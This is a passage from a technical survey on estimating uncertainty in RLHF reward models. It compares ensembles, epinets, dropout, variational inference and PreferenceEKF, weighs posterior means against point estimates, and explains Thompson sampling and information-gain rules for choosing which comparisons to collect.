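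Combining random starts with noisy data gives the exact posterior for any linear model with normal noise, but not for pairwise choices. In the three-wins example, pulling the ensemble members toward random starts without using noisy data gives a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.64, about a fifth too small.

The loss of a large network has many minima, and ensemble members can end up in different ones without any penalty. But if only a linear last layer is trainable, all the members approach the same solution as training continues, and their disagreement shrinks toward zero.

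*RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls each ensemble member toward its starting weights, and uses the penalty strength that gives the best validation results. For two of the ten base models, that strength was zero. The penalty therefore acts as a tuning parameter and doesn't represent a belief about the reward.

Ensembles are also limited because their members usually share a pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving found that members built this way were too similar. Yang and colleagues cite later work that penalises similarity between adapters, and other work in which selecting for high reward exploited several members' errors at once.

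### Random prior networks and epistemic neural networks

Developers can also create disagreement by giving each member its own prior network, a random network whose weights never change. The member's reward is the sum of the outputs of this network and a trainable one. Training makes the trainable part cancel the random part where comparisons constrain the reward. Elsewhere the random part remains, so the members disagree. In the measurement example, this is equivalent to the pull toward a random start, because writing d = d₀ + t and penalising t² is the same as penalising (d − d₀)².

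*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes epistemic neural networks, which generalize ensembles. An epistemic neural network takes an output x and a random index z, and computes f(x, z). Variation in f(x, z) across values of z represents uncertainty that more data could resolve. Fixing z and scoring every output gives one posterior sample. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is a whole number from 1 to K that selects a member.

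The epinet, a small network attached to a large one, is a version that needs less computation. It takes z and the large network's features as input and adds a correction to the large network's prediction. Part of the epinet is trainable and part is a fixed prior network. The large network processes each output only once, and each additional sample then requires one pass through the small network.

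The paper tested these designs on small simulated decision problems using Thompson sampling, which chooses each action based on a single posterior sample. The epinet performed at least as well as large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. These tests didn't involve reward models, so they don't show that an epinet would work as well with a large language model's features.

One example shows why it matters that a posterior sample is a complete function. Every action but one pays out with probability 0.5, independently each time. The remaining action either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The predicted chance of a payout is therefore 0.5 for every action, so an agent that looks at one prediction at a time can't tell which action is worth trying. An agent that predicts two payouts together can, because two payouts from the unusual action always match.

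The two poems and the two news summaries in the earlier examples also have identical single predictions, but the posterior samples imply that two annotators should agree about the news summaries 90% of the time and about the poems only half the time. On the paper's simulated prediction problems, most methods did about equally well on single predictions but differed clearly on joint ones.

### Dropout

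Dropout sets a random subset of a network's units to zero at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but they can leave it on and score outputs under several random masks, each of which zeroes a different subset of units. Each mask gives a slightly different reward function, which stands in for a posterior sample. Developers have to score all the outputs under the same mask for the scores to come from a single function.

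This requires training only one model, and extra samples take little compute if the dropout layer is near the end of the network. *RewardUQ* applies the method to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, an answer's reward is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its probability. The test used 20 masks with dropout rates between 1% and 10%.

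The drawback of dropout is that its rate largely determines the spread of the sampled rewards. For example, a reward model with one feature and a dropout rate of 30% drops that feature in 30% of samples and gives all outputs the same reward, however many comparisons it was trained on. A real posterior would narrow with more data. Larger networks can partly compensate by distributing information across many units, but nothing in the method ties the remaining spread to the amount of data.

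### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a family of distributions that is easy to sample from and searches for the member q that is closest to the posterior. In practice, it maximises

E_q[log p(D | r)] − KL(q, prior).

The first term is larger when q puts more weight on reward functions that explain the choices. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from the prior. Gradient descent can maximise this expression while training the network, so the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary training run.

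How well a variational approximation q matches the posterior depends on the family of distributions q is chosen from. A common choice treats all the weights as independent, which makes q too narrow when they are correlated in the posterior. If two weights have a normal posterior with correlation 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each less than half its correct standard deviation.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* uses this approach in a model whose reward is a sum of factors. Each output activates some factors, and each factor has a weight shared across all outputs. Activations and weights can't be negative, and their gamma priors favour values near zero, so the model should rely on few factors.

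The approximate posterior for each activation and weight is a Weibull distribution, which also covers only positive numbers. A sample from it is λ(−log u)^(1/k), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and λ and k are learned. The epistemic uncertainty is in the shared weights, so one draw of all of them corresponds to one posterior sample.

This design, trained on 40,000 comparisons with a 2-billion-parameter model, ranked 74.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On HHH-Alignment, a test from a different source, the figures were 83.6%, 70.3% and 72.2%. The correlation between reward and answer length on a set of deliberately misleading pairs fell from 0.49 to 0.12. These results are good evidence for the sparse prior but weaker evidence about the width of the posterior, because they test only the model's ranking of outputs.

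Hong and colleagues use variational inference for a different purpose. Their reward model reads several example comparisons along with the pair it has to judge, so a user can change its standards without retraining it. For each answer it computes a utility u and a confidence s. For a pair A and B, these give

μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = log(1 + e^(s_A)) + log(1 + e^(s_B)) + 1.

The approximate posterior for the probability that A wins is Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ). Its mean is μ, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and it becomes more concentrated as τ grows. This distribution covers the choice probability for a single pair, not the whole reward function, so samples from it don't give a consistent set of scores for many outputs.

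Training penalises the distance between this distribution and the uniform Beta(1, 1) prior, with weight λ/N, where N is the number of example comparisons. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for one pair is lowest when

τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, one example gives τ = 12 and μ = 0.92, while 16 examples give τ = 162 and μ = 0.994. So μ stays below 1, as intended. But the best τ depends only on the prior, λ and N. The same τ is optimal even when annotators disagree about similar pairs, no matter how many such pairs are in the training data. Updating a Beta(1, 1) prior exactly would give τ = 5 after three comparisons of a pair and τ = 102 after a hundred. So τ isn't a reliable measure of the amount of evidence about a particular pair.

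The penalty helped in practice, though the test covered μ but not τ. Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the example comparisons and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two fractions was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.25 without it.

### Calibration and the RewardUQ comparison

A reward model is well calibrated if outputs to which it gives an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and finding the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the fraction of wins. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

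A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful predictions. A model that gives 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the test set includes each pair in both orders. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), also improves when a model separates likely winners from likely losers. So does log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. None of these measures separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since each evaluates one averaged prediction at a time.

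*RewardUQ* therefore also evaluates intervals. Each method gives an output a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval is r ± βu, where the researchers choose β. The highest plausible chance that A beats B is calculated from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lowest from the opposite ends. The bound calibration error counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside these limits, so very wide intervals would get a perfect score.

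To balance this, the comparison ranks methods by a score that rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident mistakes. A prediction is confident if the two outputs' intervals don't overlap. If W is the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, C the share that it ranks correctly with confidence and F the share that it ranks wrongly with confidence, the score is

C/(W + 0.2(1 − W)) − F/((1 − W) + 0.2W).

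For example, a model with W = 0.8, C = 0.5 and F = 0.04 scores 0.48.

These intervals ignore the correlation between the two rewards. Suppose A and B are identical and each has a reward of 2 ± 1. Their rewards must be equal, but the calculation gives a range of 0.12 to 0.88 for A's chance of winning. The score also depends on β, which was 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer and 2 for the small-network ensemble and dropout.

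The study compared four methods: a Laplace approximation on the last layer, an ensemble of small networks, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, and dropout with DPO. It trained them on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark. The base language models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, but the adapter ensemble and dropout were used only with models of up to 4 billion because of the compute they required.

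The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the small-network ensemble beat it on the smallest dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. They did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can change the features, when they used a general-purpose model. The gains from increasing model size diminished, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

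Calibration was similar across methods, with an expected calibration error typically below 0.1. One exception was the small-network ensemble, whose bound error rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model.

Starting from a trained reward model helps, but it complicates the Bayesian interpretation. Those models had already learned from about 26 million comparisons, roughly 100 to 400 times as many as in the study's own datasets. The Laplace posterior treats the resulting features as fixed, so it does not cover most of what the model has learned about preferences.

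*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether a better score leads to better choices of comparisons or better language models.

### PreferenceEKF

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tests several approximations while the reward model is being used to collect its own training data. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a normal distribution over a small set of coordinates that control the whole network. It updates this distribution after each answer without reusing earlier answers.

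The full weight vector is θ = Az + θ*, where z has 200 coordinates and A and θ* are fixed. To find A, the program trains the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps and saves 200 of the weight vectors from training. The main directions in which these vectors vary give A, and the final weight vector is θ*. A random A also works and needs no initial data.

The update comes from the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the object is z, which has mean m and covariance Σ, and the measurement is the annotator's answer y, which is 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise. For each answer, the filter does the following:

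1. Predict the probability p that A wins, using the mean m.
2. Compute h = p(1 − p)(∇r(A) − ∇r(B)), which is how p changes with each coordinate of z.
3. Compute the predicted variance of the answer, S = hᵀΣh + V, where V is an assumed noise variance.
4. Compute the gain, K = Σh/S.
5. Change m to m + K(y − p) and Σ to Σ − S·KKᵀ.

A surprising answer moves the mean a long way, especially along uncertain directions. Zhou and Biyik repeat the linear approximation five times per answer to improve accuracy, and add a little variance to Σ between answers. The program samples from the posterior by drawing z from the normal distribution and converting it to a full set of weights.

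The filter's updates depend heavily on the noise variance V. Zhou and Biyik set V = 0.07, the variance of a choice that goes the expected way about 92% of the time. This suits their simulated annotators, who make mistakes in roughly 5–15% of comparisons, but it is too low for close calls, where the variance is 0.25. With a standard normal prior on d, one win should move the mean to 0.41. A single filter update moves it to 0.40 with V = 0.25 and to 0.94 with V = 0.07. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to all their noise settings.

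The main experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. For each task, a reward model with two hidden layers of 64 units learned from the initial eight comparisons of short recordings and then 60 more. Simulated annotators answered according to the true reward. Each method ran 12 times per task, with comparisons chosen either at random or for their expected information gain. The alternatives were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over all the weights, and MCMC on the last layer.

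The table gives differences in how quickly and how well the models learned to predict new choices, measured by the area under the log-likelihood curve. Positive numbers in the last column mean that PreferenceEKF did better.

| Method | Chosen minus random comparisons | PreferenceEKF minus this method |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
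| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat the ensemble, dropout and Laplace, and roughly matched last-layer MCMC. It gained little or nothing from choosing its comparisons, so its advantage probably comes from learning more from each answer. The ensemble gained the most from choosing comparisons but still did worse than PreferenceEKF.

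PreferenceEKF used 100 posterior samples and the ensemble only five, but PreferenceEKF still did best when every method used five, so the number of samples doesn't explain the result. A larger ensemble did narrow the gap in a separate test. With five samples each, PreferenceEKF assigned the observed choices a geometric mean probability of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the ensemble. With 100 samples each, the figures were 0.77 and 0.73.

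The methods differed more in speed. With chosen comparisons, a PreferenceEKF run took 12 minutes. The ensemble took about five times as long, Laplace took 355 minutes, and last-layer MCMC took 780 minutes. This setup favours PreferenceEKF, as Zhou and Biyik acknowledge, because the other methods retrained on all the data after every answer. When they limited the other methods to a similar amount of computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn the preferences. Last-layer MCMC still worked but was still slower than PreferenceEKF.

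PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble, but those figures come from only three runs on one walking task. Plots pooled across all the tasks also showed PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC as the best calibrated.

When the answers came from crowdsourced humans instead of simulations, none of the methods predicted choices well, and none benefited from choosing its comparisons. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which a normal distribution can't represent because it has only one peak.

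It is also unclear whether the method would work for language models. The networks in the main experiments had only about 5,000 weights, and the largest in the speed tests had about two million. The method assigns no uncertainty to changes outside its two hundred directions, which may be too few for a network a thousand times larger.

Zhou and Biyik also trained control policies on the learned rewards. The policies performed similarly across all the methods, even though the reward models clearly differed in how well they predicted choices. These policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

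## What a full posterior adds to a point estimate

Training a policy on a learned reward uses one number per output. There is a simple argument that the spread of the posterior shouldn't affect this training, and it applies to many other uses of reward models.

### The sceptic's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The system has to choose exactly one output.
2. The value of an output is linear in its reward, so a gain of 2 is worth exactly twice as much as a gain of 1.
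3. Nothing that anyone learns afterwards will affect a later choice.

The expected value of an output is then its reward averaged over the posterior, so the best choice is the output with the highest posterior mean reward. Two posteriors with the same means lead to the same choice, even if one is far wider. A developer could therefore compute the means and discard the rest of the posterior.

The posterior mean reward is enough to choose the output with the highest expected reward, and the same holds for whole policies. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, and the weights don't depend on the rewards. Averaging the policy's value over the posterior therefore gives its value under the mean reward.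 *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the result in terms of Bayesian regret, the expected shortfall from the policy that would be best if the reward were known. The result also covers the usual RLHF objective, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't depend on the reward.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for any p-norm of the losses across starting states, but the proof works only when the losses are added up (p = 1). A higher p penalises large losses more than proportionally, which is a form of risk aversion and conflicts with the second premise.

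Some researchers have computed a posterior and then used only its mean. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, inferred what people want from the state in which they leave their surroundings. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a room suggests that they care about vases. One version of the method sampled the posterior with MCMC and averaged the samples into a single reward function. It was slower and noisier than fitting a point estimate by gradient ascent, so the researchers didn't test it further. They suggested using the full distribution for risk-averse policies and for asking the person about uncertain features, each of which violates one of the premises.

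### Four answers

A small example helps to show what the mean leaves out. Suppose a system can give one of four answers, and its posterior is as follows:

| Answer | Possible rewards | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for certain | 1 |
| B | 3 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 or −4, equally likely | −2 |
| D | −4 when C is 0, and 0 when C is −4 | −2 |

B's reward is independent of the rewards of C and D. Under the three premises, the system should give answer A, whose expected reward is 1.

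Suppose the system could learn B's reward before choosing. With probability 1/4 the reward is 3, and the system switches to B. Otherwise it stays with A and gets 1. The expected reward is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, so learning B's reward raises the expected reward by 0.5. Learning the rewards of C and D would add nothing, because neither can be better than A.

The four means don't contain this information. If B's reward were known to be exactly 0.75, the means would be the same, but asking about B would be pointless.

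### The posterior mean is not the usual fit

Even if all three premises hold, the argument supports using the posterior mean, while most developers use the maximum-likelihood fit. The two can rank outputs differently, just as they ranked the driver with a single good race differently in Caron and Doucet's data. Computing the posterior mean correctly required accounting for how little evidence there was about that driver.

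A correct posterior mean also removes one cause of overoptimization. The output with the highest maximum-likelihood score often has a score that is too high by chance, and this gets worse with more candidates. Posterior means discount scores backed by little evidence. If the prior and the likelihood are right, the true reward of the selected output equals its posterior mean on average, regardless of how many candidates the system compares. A sceptic can reasonably say that a better point estimate would fix much of what people attribute to the lack of uncertainty estimates.

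A penalised fit gives the peak of the posterior, which isn't the mean either. B's most probable reward is 0, but its mean is 0.75. If A's reward were 0.5, A would rank above B by most probable reward but below it by mean.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim argue that the posterior's peak is a better choice than its mean. Their example has five states in a row, with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right end. One action usually moves right, and the other returns to the left end. An expert always tries to move right. Under the reward function at the peak, this is also the best action in every state, but under the posterior mean, the best action in the leftmost state is to return. Choi and Kim attribute this to the mean averaging over many reward functions that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour.

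They also compared the two in simulated grid worlds, using the prior from which they had drawn the true rewards. The table gives the shortfall from the expert's value, averaged over ten datasets.

| Grid and number of reward weights | Posterior mean | Posterior peak |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 0.90 | 0.77 |

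This doesn't refute the theorem. The exact posterior mean can do worse on a particular reward function, but not on average if the model is right. The gaps must come from something else, such as sampling error in the MCMC estimate of the mean, a mismatch between the assumed and actual expert, or chance. They do show that an approximate posterior mean can be worse than a good point estimate.

### Dropping the premises

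The second premise, that value is linear in reward, is doubtful for Bradley-Terry rewards. Their scale reflects how consistently annotators prefer one output to another, not how much better that output is. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, so the reward difference would be large even if the typo did little harm.

Risk aversion can change the choice. Suppose B's better reward were 5 instead of 3. Its mean would then be 1.25, higher than A's. But if the developer wants as many users as possible to prefer the answer to an older model's answer, which has a reward of 0, A would win 73% of the time. B would win 99% of the time if its reward is 5 and 50% if it is 0, which averages to 62%, so A would be the better choice. This win rate is a common measure of success for language models. Because it is not linear in the reward, the developer needs the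 full distribution of each answer's reward to calculate it here, but does not need to know how the rewards of different answers are related.

That relation matters when the system can show several outputs. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) give an example in which a service recommends two of four films to a new user, who is equally likely to be either of two types.

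| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first type enjoys it | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the second type enjoys it | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Ranking films by their averages leads to recommending films 3 and 4, which give the user a 1 − 0.27 × 0.50, or about 87%, chance of enjoying at least one. With films 1 and 2 the chance is almost 100%, because they cover both types. Nobody could find this pair from the averages, or even from the exact distribution for each film on its own.

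If the system can ask questions before it decides, the posterior shows which questions could change its decision. In the four-answer example, a question about B could be worth up to 0.5 and a question about C or D is worth nothing. Real comparisons are noisy, so one comparison between A and B would be worth less than 0.5.

The posterior also helps a system that can't choose its questions but keeps learning from whatever data arrive. Wen and colleagues consider a learner that updates its parameters after each observation, possibly without keeping the old data. They prove that for its future predictions to be nearly as good as the exact posterior's, its parameters must retain nearly all the information in the old data about future outcomes jointly, even if the predictions are scored one at a time. A point estimate lacks some of that information. It doesn't record whether a predicted probability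 of 0.5 rests on a thousand answers or none, so it doesn't determine how far the next answer should move that probability.

If declining to answer has a fixed, known value, it is a fifth option, and the system should decline when every mean is below that value, whatever the spread of the posterior. A rule such as "decline if the reward is below 0" also needs another source of information to locate 0, because comparisons don't determine it.

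The posterior does matter if declining means passing the decision to someone who knows more. An expert who knew all four rewards would average 1.5, while the system obtains 1 by answering on its own, so handing over is worthwhile if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.5. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the related decision of whether a learner has seen enough demonstrations of a task. It uses value-at-risk, a near-worst-case value under the posterior over rewards, rather than an average.

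### Why error bars on single outputs are not enough

Many systems report a mean and a standard deviation for each output. This is more than a point estimate, but it doesn't determine how uncertain the difference between two outputs is. For rewards with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂.

Suppose two answers to the same prompt have mean rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the rewards have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their difference is 4 + 4 − 7.6 = 0.4, and its standard deviation is 0.63. With a normal posterior, the first answer is better with probability 0.94. If the rewards were independent, the standard deviation would be 2.83 and the probability 0.64. High correlations are likely in practice, because two answers to the same prompt often share many features.

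With intervals of one standard deviation, the method in *RewardUQ* would give a range of 0.05 to 0.99 for the chance that an annotator picks the first answer. Taking one standard deviation either side of the mean reward difference gives 0.59 to 0.84.

Separate error bars can also understate the uncertainty in the difference between two rewards. The rewards of C and D each have a standard deviation of 2, but their correlation is −1, so the standard deviation of their difference is 4.

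With posterior samples, the developer can avoid both errors by subtracting one output's reward from the other's within each sample and looking at the spread of the differences.

### Joint predictive loss

Whether a reward model has captured these relations is testable, but not by scoring its predictions one at a time. Joint predictive loss scores predictions for several choices together. Let c₁, …, c_τ be the observed choices in τ comparisons. The loss is

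−log P(c₁, …, c_τ | D),

averaged over many such groups. With M posterior samples r₁, …, r_M, the probability inside the logarithm is approximately

(1/M) × Σₘ ∏ᵢ P(cᵢ | rₘ).

The choices are independent within each sample, so their probabilities are multiplied before averaging over samples. When τ = 1, this is the ordinary log loss. A point estimate has only one reward function, so it always treats the choices as independent.

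For the two news summaries in the earlier example, the posterior and a point estimate of 0.5 have the same expected loss, 0.69, on a single choice. Their expected losses differ when two annotators judge the pair, because only the posterior predicts that the annotators will probably agree. If the posterior is right, its expected joint loss is 1.01 and the point estimate's is 1.39. With ten annotators, the losses are 2.7 and 6.9.

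Wen and colleagues connect this loss to the quality of decisions. Suppose a decision's payoff is between 0 and 1 and depends only on τ outcomes. If the learner's joint predictions for those outcomes have an expected KL divergence of ε from the exact posterior's, acting on them instead of the exact posterior's lowers expected payoff by at most √(2ε). That expected divergence equals the joint loss minus a constant that is the same for every learner, so both rank learners the same way.

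Their guarantee for repeated choices among K actions is weaker because it includes a loss of K/√(2τ) per step, where τ is the number of steps ahead that the learner predicts accurately. With ten actions, this term is below 1, the largest possible loss, only if τ is greater than 50.

Joint loss is hard to measure on text. Two randomly chosen comparisons usually have little to do with each other, so a test would need very large groups to detect dependence. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes a shortcut called dyadic sampling. The evaluator draws two inputs at random, then fills a group of size τ by repeatedly picking one of the two. Each input is likely to come up several times, as if several annotators had judged the same pair. Using this measure, the paper found significant differences between methods on real data. It also found that scores on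 *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a set of simulated prediction problems, predicted these results well.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied dyadic sampling to reward models. It compared a point estimate, one small network on top of a frozen Gemini Nano language model, with an ensemble of ten such networks. Both learned from 40,000 comparisons judged by a simulated annotator. Their ordinary losses were similar, but the ensemble's joint loss was much lower.

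The ensemble had ten times as many trainable weights, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference, since Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried point-estimate networks with up to 16 times as many units per layer and saw no substantial improvement. A larger caveat is that a point estimate can't represent dependence between choices, so it starts at a disadvantage on this measure. The result shows that the ensemble's disagreement carries information about the reward, but not that the ensemble is close to the exact posterior. The same ensemble was also useful for choosing which comparisons to collect.

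### Greedy choice against posterior sampling

A more direct test is to give two systems the same model and let only one use the model's uncertainty. One system is greedy and always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, while the other uses Thompson sampling.

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, ran this test on content moderation. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters received batches of 32 texts and chose whether to publish each one. The reward was 1 for publishing a harmless text, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one, and 0.5 for not publishing. Since the reward for not publishing was the same for every text, it gave no information about the text. The model received these rewards directly, not as comparisons. Each method ran 20 times on each of four datasets, with 100 batches per run.

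The payoffs can stop the greedy system from learning. Publishing a text that is toxic with probability p earns 1 − 1.5p on average, which is more than the 0.5 earned by not publishing only if p is below 1/3. In three of the datasets, between 36% and 50% of the texts counted as toxic. A greedy system that can't yet tell the texts apart will therefore publish nothing, so it gets no feedback on which texts were harmless. Felicioni and colleagues show runs in which the greedy system kept choosing the worse action, and its results varied widely between runs.

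They measured regret, the average reward lost compared with a policy that knows which texts are toxic:

| Thompson sampling with | Regret compared with greedy |
|---|---|
| Laplace approximation on the last layer | lower on all four datasets, and the lowest of all methods |
| Epinet | lower on all four |
| Diagonal Laplace approximation on all weights | lower on three, similar on film reviews |
| Dropout | lower on two, similar on film reviews and offensive tweets |

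The last-layer Laplace and dropout versions can be compared most directly with the greedy system, because they used the same network and training loss. The epinet version added a small network, and the diagonal Laplace version used a different loss. The last-layer Laplace version also did best when Felicioni and colleagues repeated one task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These results are good evidence that sampling helps when the seemingly safe action reveals nothing. Comparisons between two outputs are less prone to this problem, since every answer provides some information about both.

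Thompson sampling only helps if the samples represent epistemic uncertainty. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) considers a system that samples a possible outcome of each action instead of a possible average reward. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other's reward is known to be normally distributed with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. A sampled outcome of the worse action is above 0 about 31% of the time, so the system picks that action in about 31% of rounds forever. Neither the greedy system nor correct Thompson sampling would ever pick it, because its average reward is already known to be below 0.

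*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a controlled test in RLHF. It compares online training with a point-estimate reward model against a version that uses an ensemble to select responses. Both build on the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and have about the same number of parameters. The point estimate has a linear output layer and the ensemble consists of small networks, but giving the point estimate a small network didn't improve it. In the paper's main result, the full system matched ordinary RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels. That system also updates both models continually and changes the training signal, so the saving doesn't measure the ensemble's contribution alone.

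Theory also supports greedy choice even when learning continues. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies training with the usual KL penalty. In each round, the learner gets a comparison between one answer from its current policy and one from the reference model (the model before RLHF). It refits the preference or reward model by maximum likelihood and adopts the policy that is optimal for that fit. Cumulative regret after T rounds grows only as log T, the same rate as earlier methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, the greedy method performed about as well as those methods.

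The penalty is what makes this possible. The optimal policy gives answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(ηr(y)),

where π₀ is the reference model and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The policy is therefore always random, unlike the greedy system in the moderation test. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can't make any answer more than e^η times as likely, or less than e^(−η) times as likely, as the reference model does. In the four-answer example, if the reference model gives each answer equally often and η is 1, a policy based on the posterior means gives A 53% of the time and B 41%. Evidence about B keeps arriving although nobody is looking for it.

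The penalty also reduces the loss from failing to discover a good answer. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts and η is 1, even the optimal policy gives it fewer than three times in a million, so missing it barely lowers the objective. Both protections weaken as η grows. Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences contains the factor e^η, which is 2.7 when η is 1 and about 22,000 when η is 10. In the four-answer example, B's share of the policy's answers falls to 8% at η = 10, and most of the evidence about B then comes from the reference model.

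## Choosing the comparison that reveals most about the reward

Developers who collect their own comparisons can choose which pairs of outputs to send to annotators. An acquisition rule scores each candidate pair, and annotators compare the pair with the highest score. One family of rules is designed to gain as much information as possible about the whole reward function, regardless of how it will later be used.

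### Information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an event has probability p, its entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.29 bits at p = 0.95 and 0 when the outcome is certain. The information gain of a comparison is the amount by which its answer y reduces the entropy of the posterior over reward functions r, on average:

H(r) − E_y[H(r | y)].

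This is hard to compute as written. The entropy of a distribution over thousands of weights is difficult to estimate, and every possible answer to every candidate pair needs its own updated posterior. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems by rearranging the formula:

1. The information gain equals the average of log p(r | y) − log p(r) over reward functions and answers.
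2. By Bayes' theorem, p(r | y)/p(r) = p(y | r)/p(y), so it also equals the average of log p(y | r) − log p(y).
3. The average of −log p(y) is the entropy of the predicted answer, and the average of −log p(y | r) is the entropy that remains when r is known.

The result is

information gain = H(y) − E_r[H(y | r)].

With M posterior samples r₁, …, r_M, let pₘ = σ(rₘ(A) − rₘ(B)) be the chance that A wins under sample m, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. Then

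information gain ≈ h(p̄) − (1/M) × Σₘ h(pₘ).

This needs only samples from the current posterior. A pair scores high when the samples give confident but conflicting predictions, which is why Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

A point estimate is the case M = 1. The two terms are then equal and every pair scores zero, so the rule can't rank pairs. Small ensembles underestimate the gain. When the samples differ only a little, the estimate is roughly 1 − 1/M times the true value, so with five members the scores are about a fifth too low. Since this affects all pairs similarly, the noise in the scores is probably a bigger problem than the bias.

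Sampling isn't necessary if the posterior of the reward difference is normal, as in the Laplace approximation. Houlsby and colleagues replace the logistic function with the very similar cumulative normal distribution and derive a formula that uses only the mean and variance of the difference. When the two outputs have equal mean rewards, the formula gives 0.28 bits if the standard deviation of the difference is 1, and 0.67 bits if it is 3.

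The formula also handles unknowns that nobody wants to learn about, such as how careful an annotator is. Plain information gain would give a question a higher score for revealing the annotator's carefulness. Houlsby and colleagues prevent this by averaging each prediction in the second term over the unwanted unknowns before taking its entropy.

Choosing the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so these methods choose one question at a time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show in *Asking Easy Questions* that, if the candidates form a finite set and sampling error is negligible, this approach gives at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence when it asks about three times as many questions as that sequence contains.

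### Why predictive entropy fails

A simpler rule keeps only the first term, the predictive entropy h(p̄). It picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, which is the one with p̄ closest to 0.5.

The pair of goldfish poems and the pair of news summaries both have p̄ = 0.5, so both have a predictive entropy of 1 bit. For the poems, every posterior sample gives 0.5, so the second term is also 1 bit and the information gain is zero. For the summaries, half the samples give 0.95 and half give 0.05, so the second term is 0.29 bits and the information gain is 0.71 bits.

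Predictive entropy therefore can't distinguish a comparison that would reduce uncertainty about the reward from one that wouldn't. It can also keep selecting the same pair, because after a thousand readers have split evenly over the poems, p̄ is still 0.5 and the pair still has the maximum score.

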